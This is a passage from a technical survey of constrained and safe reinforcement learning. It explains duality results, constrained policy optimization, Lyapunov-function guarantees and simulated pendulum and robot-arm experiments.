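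They tested the method on six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average torque. Average torque ended between 15.2% and 26.7%, with three of the six robots slightly above the limit. A fixed penalty of 0.1 kept four robots below 25% but left the other two at 28.5% and 32.8%. Adapting the penalty thus saved the designers from tuning it separately for each robot, although it did not enforce the limit exactly.

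### A correct price without a correct policy

For finite CMDPs, linear programming shows that the constrained problem and its dual have the same value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extended this result to continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. The proof starts with two policies, each optimal for its own set of cost limits. The possible occupation measures form a convex set, so some policy has the average of the two policies' occupation measures, and its return and costs are also the averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limits, which under Slater's condition implies that the problem and its dual have the same value.

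The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely approximate every policy. They acknowledged that commonly used networks often cannot, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A bell curve, for example, cannot represent a policy that steers sharply left half the time and sharply right the other half.

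They also proved that repeatedly updating the Lagrange multipliers brings the dual value close to the optimum, if the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each setting of the multipliers. This result does not extend to the policy itself. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, shows why this matters. It describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much time as possible in the corridor between them. Under the optimal policy, an agent in the corridor enters either room with equal probability, and an agent in a room stays or leaves with equal probability. No fixed weighting of the three places forces an agent to learn this policy, and the multiplier updates are not guaranteed to converge to it.

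Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the Lagrange multipliers after training. The policy receives the current multipliers as additional inputs and has learned how to act for different values of them. For example, if the agent must divide its time among several rooms and has spent too little in one, the multiplier for that room rises and the agent returns there. They proved that the long-run averages of a single run then satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and that the reward is close to optimal. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on an average over many runs, but it still allows long periods of violation if the agent makes up for them later.

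Other researchers have looked for algorithms whose final policy is good by itself. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that most guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture requires storing every policy and drawing one at random, and the drawn policy may exceed the limit by a wide margin. They show that a standard primal-dual method oscillates on a problem with one state and two actions, much like the fast/slow example.

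Lu and colleagues use entropy regularisation, which adds a small reward for randomness. With a weight of 0.05 on this bonus in the fast/slow problem, the best policy's probability of playing fast declines smoothly as the Lagrange multiplier rises, instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at 0.8. The probability equals 0.3 at a multiplier of about 0.84, so an algorithm that finds this multiplier also finds the right policy.

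The remaining question is how much computation this takes. Lu and colleagues count policy-gradient evaluations, each of which calculates how to improve the policy at the current price. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number they need for a final error of ε grows as

- 1/ε² if the agent solves the regularised problem accurately after every price change,
- 1/ε⁵ if it makes a single policy update per price change, and
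- 1/ε^3.5 if it makes a single update but starts from a good solution for the first price.

These methods need about 100, 100,000 and 3,200 times as many evaluations to make the error ten times smaller. These are upper bounds, so actual runs may need far fewer. An earlier bound by Müller and colleagues (2024), for problems with a fixed number of steps, grew as 1/ε¹⁰. Most other results assumed that the agent may start in any state, which is false for a robot that always starts at its charger. The new results don't need this assumption and allow several constraints, a combination that researchers had been seeking. They apply to small problems with a separate entry for each state and to a simple class of parametrised policies, but not to deep neural networks. They cover only the final policy, so the agent may still break its limits while learning.

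### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to respect the limits. The most direct way is to consider only feasible policies at each update. To do this, the agent would have to know the cost of a new policy π′ without trying it, and it has data only from its current policy π.

Their solution starts from an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford used in 2002. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the additional expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π straight away. For any two policies,

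J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the discounted shares of time that π′ spends in them and the actions come from π′. To see why this holds, imagine running π′ and noting at each step how much more its action costs than continuing with π would have. These differences add up to the whole difference in cost. The same identity holds for the reward.

The shares of time are those of the new policy, which the agent has not yet run. Achiam and colleagues replaced them with the current policy's shares, which the agent can estimate from its data, to get the surrogate cost.

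The can-collecting robot's expected discounted number of rescues must not exceed 0.35. Suppose that when its battery is low, it currently searches with probability 50%, at an expected cost of 0.215. If it raises this probability to 70%, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.335, which is within the limit. But searching more on a low battery also makes the robot spend more of its time in that state, 51% instead of 43%, so the true cost is 0.357, which exceeds the limit.

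The error is smaller when the policy changes less, so Achiam and colleagues added a trust region. They measured the change in policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. The average divergence over the states the agent visits must not exceed δ. With δ = 0.01, the robot can go from 50% to about 61% in one update. The surrogate then predicts a cost of 0.279, and the true cost is 0.285. The step is about half as large as before, and the error is about a quarter as large.

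Each update of constrained policy optimization (CPO) therefore looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those in the trust region whose surrogate cost is at most d.

### How CPO computes an update

A neural network has too many parameters to solve this problem exactly. CPO approximates the return and the cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic function. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

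maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost, and c = J_C(π) − d is how far the current policy's cost is above the limit, with a negative value if it is below. The matrix H describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction.

The dual of this small problem has one multiplier λ for the trust region and one multiplier ν for the cost. It is to minimise

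(g − νb)ᵀH⁻¹(g − νb) / 2λ − νc + λδ

over λ and ν, neither of which may be negative. With one constraint there are only two unknowns, however large the network, and Achiam and colleagues give a formula for them. The update is then

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ.

A Lagrangian method also moves in the direction of g − νb, adjusted by H⁻¹ if it uses the same kind of trust region. The two methods differ in how they set ν. A Lagrangian method carries ν over from one update to the next and corrects it gradually, whereas CPO recalculates it at each update from the current excess, so there is no lag. Inverting H would take far too much computation, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve linear equations approximately.

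Three further devices deal with the errors that remain:

- **Recovery step.** If the current policy exceeds the limit by more than √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), no step within the trust region can satisfy the linearised constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b, which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows.
- **Line search.** CPO shortens the proposed step until the estimates from its data satisfy the conditions that the straight lines only approximated.
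- **Cost shaping.** Achiam and colleagues added to the cost of each step the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, in most tasks within the next 20 steps. A small neural network learns this prediction during training. Since the addition is never negative, a policy that satisfies the stricter limit also satisfies the original one, even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only make the safety margin unreliable.

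### Testing the guarantee with numbers

The theory behind CPO bounds the error of the surrogate. At each step, the new policy may choose a different action from the old one, and this can alter where the agent is for the rest of the run. The total difference between the two sets of state shares is therefore at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on that average difference. The result is that after an exact CPO update the cost is at most

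d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

In this formula, ε is the largest change in expected total cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards. A value of 0.1 units of cost is mild.

If the cost per step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound can be compared with this maximum:

| γ | δ | ε | Excess allowed by the bound | Largest possible total cost |
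|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 140 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 563 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.0000005 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 100 |

In the second row, the permitted excess is larger than any cost the agent could incur, so the bound rules out nothing. The trust region would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce this excess to 1. Achiam and colleagues used the γ and δ of the third row in all their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10.

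The bound is also very pessimistic. For the robot's step from 50% to 61%, it allows an excess of about 0.19, while the surrogate was wrong by only 0.006. The proof therefore gives no useful limit on the violation at the settings people use, though this does not mean that CPO is unsafe.

The proof still supports some weaker claims. The error disappears as the steps become smaller, and does so faster than √δ when the policy changes little in every state, because ε then shrinks as well. The excess is measured from the limit d rather than from the previous policy's cost, so violations do not accumulate across updates, provided that each update has a solution. If a sufficiently heavy penalty on policy changes replaces the trust region, every update stays feasible and never lowers the return, given a feasible starting policy and exact expectations. Achiam and colleagues rejected this version for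 practical use because its steps would be too small.

The abstract of "Constrained Policy Optimization" promises "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but a later passage states that the algorithm, CPO, "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training". The proof does not support the second statement for the version used in the experiments, which also relies on linear approximations and a limited number of samples. The evidence that this version keeps costs close to the limit comes from simulations.

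### What came from the 1990s and what came from policy gradients

CPO takes its problem from the theory of the 1990s, along with the theorem that justifies searching only among stationary policies. Its algorithm comes from research on policy gradients. Kakade and Langford supplied the identity, and the trust region and conjugate gradient method came from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both the TRPO and CPO papers. The multipliers in CPO belong to the small problem it solves at each update, and ordinary convex optimisation justifies them without any theorem about CMDPs.

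CPO's bound on violations holds for any set of policies that contains the current one, whether or not the best policy is in that set, so it doesn't depend on the older theory either. The theorem on stationary policies shows that no policy with memory can do better than the best stationary one, but CPO would work just as well without it.

The Lagrangian methods draw more on the earlier work. Paternain and colleagues need the set of occupation measures to be convex, and they cite a 1988 theorem by Borkar for this. Tessler and colleagues rely on Borkar's work on stochastic approximation for their convergence proof. Borkar, who helped develop the older mathematics, also brought it into learning with the 2005 actor-critic paper.

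## Guarantees from Lyapunov functions, 2001 to 2019

Constrained policy optimization limits how far the policy may change in one update, but at the usual settings its proven bound allows large constraint violations. Fifteen years earlier, Perkins and Barto had obtained a guarantee for every step of learning by restricting the agent's actions instead of its updates. They needed to know how the system behaves and had to find a suitable Lyapunov function by hand. Between 2017 and 2019, other researchers relaxed these requirements but obtained weaker guarantees.

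### Every permitted action makes progress

Perkins and Barto designed an agent that chooses, each second, which of a handful of controllers steers the system. The designers write the controllers so that each one lowers a Lyapunov function L. The proofs do not depend on how the agent chooses, so they hold for any learning algorithm.

Theorem 1 uses the condition from the opening section: L is positive outside the target set T, and every permitted action either leads into T or lowers L by at least Δ. From any state s outside T, the agent then reaches T within

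k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. To prove this, suppose the agent were still outside T after k steps. L would have fallen k times by at least Δ, so it would now be at most L(s) − kΔ. Since kΔ is at least L(s), that number is zero or negative. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the agent must have arrived.

L also never rises on the way, so if every dangerous state has a higher value of L than the starting state, the agent never enters one.

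Random disturbances make it unrealistic to demand that L fall at every step, and Theorem 2 asks for less. At each step the agent must choose, with probability at least q, an action that succeeds with probability at least p. Success means entering T or lowering L by Δ. L must also have an upper limit U outside T, so that the system can never drift arbitrarily far away. Then n = ⌈U/Δ⌉ successes in a row always lead to T, and the next n steps all succeed with probability at least (pq)ⁿ. The probability that the agent has still not arrived after m blocks of n steps is therefore at most

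(1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ,

which shrinks to zero as m grows. The agent reaches T with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps is certain to be enough.

The value of this weaker guarantee depends on what the agent may do between successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) had already compared three rules for how freely the learner may act. Under the strictest rule, every action the learner takes must lower L. Under a looser rule, the learner must only avoid raising L, and a separate controller that lowers L takes over at random times. Under the loosest rule, the controller still takes over at random times, but the learner may do anything in between.

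Suppose the separate controller takes over in half of all steps, and 40 of its steps are enough to reach the target. The system then arrives within 80 steps on average if the learner can never raise L. If the learner may raise L, in the worst case it undoes all the progress whenever it has control, so the system arrives only after 40 takeovers in a row, which takes about two trillion steps on average.

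### The pendulum

Perkins and Barto tried their method on a pendulum that a motor has to swing up and balance. The pendulum has length 1 and mass 1, and gravity has strength 1. Holding it out horizontally would take a torque of 1, but the motor can only manage 0.225, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, the mechanical energy is

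E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω².

This is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it is balanced upright. With a motor torque u, the velocity ω changes at the rate sin θ + u. The energy therefore changes at the rate

−ω sin θ + ω(sin θ + u) = ωu.

Gravity cancels out, and the motor adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction the pendulum is moving. This suggests the Lyapunov function L = 2 − E, which starts at 2 and has to fall to 0. Once L reaches 0, the motor switches off and the pendulum swings up towards the balanced position.

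Theorem 1 requires a minimum energy gain per step, which pushing in the direction of motion does not always provide. In some positions the motor's torque balances gravity, and a pendulum almost at rest there gains hardly any energy. The controllers therefore halve the torque near those positions. Perkins proved that each of two such controllers, one at full strength and one at half strength, adds at least a fixed amount of energy every second from any starting state.

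If that amount is 0.05, the pendulum has enough energy after at most 2/0.05 = 40 steps, no matter how the agent switches between the two controllers. The energy also never exceeds 2, which protects the equipment by keeping the angular speed at 2 or below.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent may also choose a constant push to the left or right. An agent that always pushes the same way can keep the pendulum on a cycle that never reaches the target. Theorem 2 still applies during learning because the agent takes a random action in one step out of ten, which is why Perkins and Barto set q = 0.1. Only two of the four actions are sure to add energy, so the guaranteed value of q is only 0.05, but the theorem holds for any positive q.

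However, with 40 successes needed in a row, (pq)ⁿ is about 10⁻⁵², so the theorem sets no useful limit on the waiting time. In simulation, no learning trial took longer than a minute and a half. An engineer could use the bound for the design with only the two energy-raising controllers, but would have to rely on experiments for the looser design.

### What the designers had to know

Restricting the agent to actions that lower L also excludes some good policies. The pendulum gains energy slowly near its turning points, where ω is close to zero. Pushing against the motion there is therefore faster in the long run, because the pendulum turns round sooner and spends more time at high speed. This briefly lowers the energy, so the restricted agent is not allowed to do it, and the unrestricted agents eventually did better in simulation.

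Perkins and Barto used a filter to let almost any controller drive a robot arm with three joints. At each moment, the filter checks whether the proposed torque lowers the Lyapunov function L fast enough. If it does, the arm applies that torque. Otherwise, the arm uses a standard controller that always lowers L. Both L and the standard controller came from a textbook method that first cancels gravity and the other natural forces on the arm, so the designers have to know the arm's equations of motion.

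Perkins and Barto conjectured that their approach would extend to partly unknown systems if someone could find a single function L that works for every system the agent might face. The agent could then safely learn to perform well on the system it actually faces.

### Learning the dynamics from inside a safe region

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns unknown dynamics by measuring them. The agent starts with a rough model and a policy that works close to the goal. It collects data only where it can be sure of getting back, and uses the data to work out how far it can safely go next.

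The safe area is a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system returns to its goal without leaving the set. Suppose the Lyapunov function L is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the policy lowers L at every state other than the goal where L is at most some constant c, the states with L at most c form a region of attraction. The agent therefore only needs to check whether L falls over one step from each of these states, without following a whole run.

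Berkenkamp and colleagues predict that step with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ. The uncertainty is small near earlier measurements and grows farther from them. The guarantee assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the estimate for all states, actions and times at once. The multiplier β scales this margin.

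A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. It then needs to know how much can change between grid points. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the dynamics, the policy and L are Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most a constant times that distance. If K_f, K_π and K_L are these constants, the condition at each grid point s, with a the action that the policy takes there, is

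L(μ(s, a)) + K_L βσ(s, a) < L(s) − Kτ, where K = K_L K_f (1 + K_π) + K_L.

The term with σ allows for errors in the model, and Kτ allows for the gaps in the grid. Moving by τ from a grid point changes L by at most K_Lτ. It also changes the action by at most K_πτ, and hence the next state by at most K_f(1 + K_π)τ. The value of L at the next state therefore changes by at most K_L K_f(1 + K_π)τ, and the two changes in L add up to at most Kτ.

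For example, let all three constants be 1, so that K = 3, and let τ = 0.01. At a grid point where L is 0.50, the model predicts 0.42 for the next step, with an allowance of 0.04 for model error. The left side is 0.46 and the right side is 0.47, so the point passes. On a grid twice as coarse, the right side drops to 0.44 and the point fails. If further measurements cut the allowance to 0.01, the point passes on the coarse grid too. The check always fails very close to the goal, because L is almost zero there and cannot fall by a fixed margin. In the starting region, the proof gets the decrease from the assumption that the first policy is safe.

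The algorithm repeats three steps. It looks for the policy with the largest level c at which every grid point passes. It tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those certain to lead back into the region defined by c. It then adds the measurement to the model. The agent may depart from its policy to gather data because it can always return to the policy before it leaves the region.

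Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no measurement takes the system out of it. They also proved that after finitely many measurements, the agent can safely explore at least as much as a comparison method given almost exact dynamics inside its safe set. This second result needs further assumptions, including that there is a known limit on how irregular the model's errors can be and that the agent can drive the system to any state in the region.

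### From the proof to a working algorithm

Finding the policy with the largest region of attraction is intractable, so in their simulated pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues first improved the policy and then measured its region. If the region has shrunk, the agent can return to the earlier policy. This method loses the exploration guarantee but, in principle, keeps the safety guarantee.

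Another shortcut does affect safety: they fixed β at 2 because the value the theory requires makes learning slow. They acknowledged that L then decreases with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations about one time in twenty, so on a grid with thousands of points some of the intervals will probably miss the true value. The simulated pendulum never fell, but the theorem does not cover the simulation's settings.

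The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum, which has an angle and a velocity, needs 10,000 grid points. The arm that Perkins and Barto used has three angles and three velocities and would need a trillion.

The work did make L easier to find. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total future cost from each state under a policy. Without discounting, this total equals the cost of the next step plus the total from the state after it. If every step before the goal is reached has a positive cost, the total falls at each step, as a Lyapunov function must. An agent that has learned a value function therefore already has a candidate for L. The candidate may be wrong, because the agent has only estimated it, but the grid check will reveal this.

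### A Lyapunov function for expected cost

Chow and colleagues brought the two lines together in 2018 by using a Lyapunov function to enforce the cost limit of a CMDP. They consider runs that end after a limited number of steps and do not discount. Let c(s) be the cost of a step in state s, d the limit and s₀ the starting state. The function L is zero once the run has ended and at most d at s₀. A policy π is acceptable if in every state

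c(s) + Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) L(s′) ≤ L(s),

where the sum runs over all actions and next states. In other words, L must fall on average by at least the cost of the step. Over a whole run, the expected costs therefore add up to no more than the expected fall in L. Since L starts at d or less and ends at zero, the expected total cost is at most d.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy π_B that is already feasible, such as one that minimises cost and ignores reward. The baseline's own expected future cost satisfies the condition exactly, but it leaves the agent no room to take any action that would cost more. They therefore add some slack ε(s) to the cost of each step, and define L(s) as the baseline's expected future total of cost plus slack. The condition for a new policy then becomes

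Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)) Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε(s).

Here Q_L(s, a) is the cost and slack of the current step plus the average value of L after action a. The Lyapunov condition is a single linear inequality on the action probabilities in each state, and an algorithm can check it without looking ahead.

Take a limit of 5, a baseline with an expected cost of 1 and an expected run length of 40 steps. If the slack is the same in every state, it can be

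(5 − 1) / 40 = 0.1 per step,

so L(s₀) = 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, exactly the limit. Now suppose that in some state the baseline always takes a safe route. A shortcut would raise the baseline's later expected cost by 0.3 and, because of where it comes out, lengthen the rest of the baseline's run by two steps. L is then 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 higher after the shortcut. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, the inequality requires 0.5p ≤ 0.1, so p can be at most 0.2. An action that raises L by no more than 0.1 is always allowed.

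A cruder method divides the limit by the maximum number of steps in a run and applies the result at every step. With a limit of 5 and runs of up to 200 steps, the expected cost at the next step can never exceed 5/200 = 0.025. The agent then could not deliberately cross a single obstacle with a cost of 1, although the limit would allow five. The Lyapunov condition instead compares each action with the baseline, so the agent may cross an obstacle that the baseline would also cross.

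The limit can also apply to the probability of an accident, even if the run continues afterward. Chow and colleagues add a marker to the state that records whether the agent has already entered a hazardous area, and count only the first visit.

After each update, the new policy becomes the baseline and the algorithm recalculates L. If the model is known, every policy in the sequence is feasible and none performs worse than the one before. The sequence can still stop before reaching the best policy, because once the expected cost reaches the limit, the agent can no longer accept a higher cost in one state in exchange for a lower cost in another.

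The slack can vary between states. Chow and colleagues first considered maximizing the total slack over all states, but this would give all the slack to the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visited that state once in a hundred runs, the state would get a slack of 4/0.01 = 400 and the others would get none. For learning with neural networks, they used constant slack. One network estimates the future cost and another estimates the remaining time, and together these estimates give L. The guarantee therefore depends on their accuracy.

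### When the baseline has to be nearly optimal

An optimal policy may violate the local inequality even though it meets the overall limit. Chow and colleagues proved that their method can find an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one. They measure the distance in each state by the total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If no run lasts longer than N steps and no step costs more than 1, their slack is

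ε(s) = 2N × (total variation in s),

and it must not exceed (d − baseline cost)/N in any state. Their assumption also contains a second upper limit, which can only make it stricter.

This is hard to check, as they acknowledged, because nobody knows the distance to an optimal policy before finding one. It is also very hard to satisfy. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 1 and N = 200, the slack can be at most 0.02, so the total variation can be at most 0.02/400 = 0.00005. If both policies are deterministic, the total variation in a state is either 0 or 1, so the baseline would already have to be optimal.

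The theorem matters mainly because it shows how dynamic programming can be used in CMDPs. Constraints on expected totals can break Bellman's principle of optimality, but once L is fixed, each state has its own set of permitted action probabilities, and the usual methods apply again. Chow and colleagues described this as the first result to connect optimal policies in CMDPs with Bellman's principle. In practice they used the repeated updates, which are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy but often came close in their simulations.

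### Correcting the action before it happens

The 2018 method chooses among a finite number of actions, whereas robots usually need continuous ones, such as a torque or a steering angle. One way to restrict these is the safety layer that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018 for constraints on a single step. It sits at the end of the policy network and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the constraint on an action a has the linear form gᵀa ≤ b, the corrected action is

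a − max(0, gᵀa − b) g / gᵀg.

If a car may accelerate by at most 2 and the network outputs an acceleration of 3, the layer reduces it to 2 and leaves the steering unchanged. Because the correction is a simple formula, the network can be trained with it built in. But a constraint on one step can act too late, since a car may keep the required distance from a wall at the next step and already be going too fast to stop.

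*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) puts the Lyapunov condition into such a layer. Since L includes the baseline's expected future cost, the correction accounts for what is likely to happen after the next step. The paper also proposes an alternative that adjusts the network's parameters, rather than its actions, until the policy meets a linear approximation of the Lyapunov conditions. Without its line search, CPO is a special case of this alternative, with a particular approximation of the constraints. Unlike CPO, both methods can also learn from data that earlier policies collected.

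Chow and colleagues again weaken the guarantee, promising only near-constraint satisfaction, because their networks only estimate the Lyapunov function L and the algorithm uses linear approximations of curved functions. Like CPO, their algorithms have a recovery rule that reduces the cost when a policy exceeds the limit.

### Altman's use of Lyapunov functions

Lyapunov functions had appeared in the theory of CMDPs twenty years earlier, for a different purpose. Altman (1998) studied undiscounted total costs in models with infinitely many states, where a total may be infinite or an optimal policy may not exist. One way to exclude such cases is to assume a uniform Lyapunov function. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures*, give the definition: a function μ, at least 1 everywhere, such that for every state s and every action a

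1 + Σ P(s′|s, a) μ(s′) ≤ μ(s),

where the sum leaves out the final state in which the process ends. Two technical conditions concern continuity and runs that go on for a long time. On average μ falls by at least 1 per step, so from any state s the process ends after at most μ(s) steps on average, whatever the agent does.

Without a suitable Lyapunov function, an optimal policy may not exist, as an example by Piunovskiy and Zhang shows. The states are 1, 2, 3, …, and the agent earns 1 for every step until the process ends. If it waits in state x, the process ends with probability 1/2ˣ. If it climbs, the process ends with probability 1/2, and otherwise the agent moves to state x + 1. Starting from state 1, an agent that climbs n times and then waits earns 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ on average. Climbing once more before waiting always increases this average, but an agent that climbs forever earns only 2 on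 average, so no policy is optimal.

If the rewards are bounded, a uniform Lyapunov function guarantees that the expected duration is finite from any fixed starting state. The expected duration can still be infinite if the starting state is random, which Piunovskiy and Zhang say authors sometimes overlook. Altman also assumed a uniform Lyapunov function, as a stability property, to prove that some of these models have no duality gap.

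The inequality is almost the same as the one that Chow and colleagues used in 2018, with 1 in place of the cost. But Altman required it of every action as a property of the model, and did not use it to choose among actions. The can-collecting robot shows how much the guarantees differ:

| Work | What the function certifies | Where the condition must hold | For the can-collecting robot |
|---|---|---|---|
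| Altman, 1998 | The process ends after a finite expected time | For every action, on average over next states | Its working day ends eventually, whatever it does |
| Perkins and Barto, 2002 | The system reaches a target set within a known number of steps | For every permitted action and every next state | It reaches its charger within 20 steps |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | The system stays in a region and returns to its goal, with high probability | For the current policy, throughout the region | If somebody pushes it off its charger, it finds its way back |
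| Chow and colleagues, 2018 | The expected total cost stays within a limit | For the current policy, on average over actions and next states | It strands itself at most 0.35 times on average |

### Learned certificates

Berkenkamp and colleagues took a function an agent had learned and checked it on a grid. Later work on learned certificates follows the same pattern, but trains a neural network to be the Lyapunov function. A separate program, the verifier, searches for states where the function does not decrease. The network trains on these counterexamples until the verifier can prove that none remain in the region. Researchers can train the policy at the same time, so nobody has to design L by hand.

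Such a proof holds for the finished network at every state in the region, but only under the model of the system given to the verifier. It does not cover the policies that the agent tried before the proof succeeded. In 2025 verification was still the bottleneck, because the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of state variables and the size of the networks. Most verified examples were models with few variables, such as pendulums and simplified drones.

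## What the simulations found, 2002 to 2019

Perkins and Barto proved that the strictest of their agents reaches its target on every trial. Later methods relied on estimates and shortcuts that their proofs did not cover, so only experiments could show how well they worked. Almost all the experiments up to 2019 were simulations, and researchers designed and ran the tests of their own methods.

### Four ways to swing up a pendulum

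Perkins and Barto trained four agents to swing up their pendulum, each with less help than the one before:

- The restricted agent chose only between the two controllers that always add energy.
- The mixed agent could also push constantly to the left or to the right.
- The push-only agent had just the two constant pushes.
- The free agent had the constant pushes and a standard controller that balances the pendulum once it is nearly upright.

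The free agent had to control the whole movement. For the other agents, the motor switched off as soon as the pendulum had enough energy to swing to the top by itself.

Each agent went through 25 separate runs of 20,000 learning trials. A test trial followed every learning trial, and in it the agent did not learn and took no random actions. The pendulum always started at rest, hanging down. A trial timed out after 900 seconds, about 50 times as long as the task requires.

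| | Restricted | Mixed | Push-only | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first ten test trials that reached the top | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Average time, first ten test trials | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 222 s | 584 s |
| Average time, last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 19.5 s | 18.7 s |
| Average time, last 1,000 learning trials | 21.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.4 s | 22.3 s |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 s | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

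Only the restricted agent reached the top on every trial. The mixed agent had the same two energy-adding controllers but could also take other actions, and it timed out in some tests. The ban on other actions therefore prevented the failures.

Random actions made the less restricted agents more reliable. In its first ten trials, the free agent reached the top in 88% of learning trials but in only 50% of tests. The mixed and push-only agents never timed out while learning. This is probably because an agent that always pushes the same way can trap the pendulum in a cycle, which a random action breaks.

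By the end of training, the restricted agent took 12% longer than the free agent in tests, a gap of 2.3 seconds. About half of the gap came from the ban on losing energy, which kept the restricted agent from reversing the pendulum quickly. At the turning points it could only switch to the weaker of its two controllers, which helped a little. The mixed agent, which could lose energy, was 1.2 seconds faster than the restricted one, and the push-only agent was another 0.3 seconds faster. The last 0.8 seconds came mainly from the free agent having no switch-off, which let it keep accelerating after the pendulum had enough energy and then brake near the top.

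The restricted agent was slower only when neither agent acted at random. In the last 1,000 learning trials, when one action in ten was still random, it took 21.2 seconds and the unrestricted agent took 22.3. The restricted agent's random choices were between two controllers that both add energy, so they wasted little time, whereas a random push by the unrestricted agent could undo earlier progress. An agent that never stopped exploring would therefore have lost almost no time under the restriction.

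These times don't reflect a failure of some of the agents without Lyapunov-based controllers, which learned to spin the pendulum faster and faster. Perkins and Barto therefore capped its speed at 6 in their simulator. The restricted agent could never exceed a speed of 2. On real equipment, which has no such cap, the difference between the agents might have been much larger than the table suggests.

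### Random jolts and a three-jointed arm

In another test, Perkins and Barto added random jolts to the pendulum's position. The agent had to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. One agent had controllers that automatically bring the pendulum back up, so it only had to learn to hold the pendulum there. The other had to learn both tasks by either applying a constant push or not pushing.

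In the first test trial, the pendulum spent 468 seconds away from the top with the built-in controllers and 922 seconds without them. In the last 100 tests, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, so the controllers did not harm final performance on this task. In the worst test trial with the controllers, the pendulum spent 635 seconds away from the top, while without them it sometimes never reached the top.

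The robot arm had to stretch out horizontally from nine starting positions. The cost of a trial rose with the arm's distance from the target position and with the torque it used. Once a second, the agent chose one of five controllers. Two of them folded the arm up and held it away from the target. A folded arm takes less torque to swing round, but an agent that kept choosing these two would never reach the target. The restricted agent had the same controllers, but a filter made each of them lower the Lyapunov function.

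| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, first ten rounds of tests | 445 | 2,219 |
| Average cost, last 100 rounds of tests | 320 | 284 |
| Average cost, last 100 rounds of learning | 353 | 442 |
| Highest cost of a single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 |

The worst trial without the filter had about a hundred times the cost of the worst trial with it. Trials like that dominate the early average of 2,219, which has a margin of error of 1,900. Both agents ended up with lower costs than the standard controller used alone, which averaged 434. In the final tests the filter raised the cost by 13%, but while the agents were still taking random actions, the filtered agent again had the lower cost. Adding noise to the arm's movements changed little. The worst single test then had a cost of 2,488 with the filter and 244,580 without it.

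### A pendulum that must not fall

Berkenkamp and colleagues gave their agent the opposite task of keeping a pendulum from falling. The pendulum starts near the top, and the motor is too weak to lift it once it leans past a certain angle, so the agent cannot undo a fall.

The agent's first model of the pendulum had too small a mass and no friction. A policy based on that model pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region around the upright position. The agent then improved a small neural network policy while it gathered data inside the region it had certified as safe. It tried only actions close to those of its current policy, since measurements of very different actions rarely help enlarge the region.

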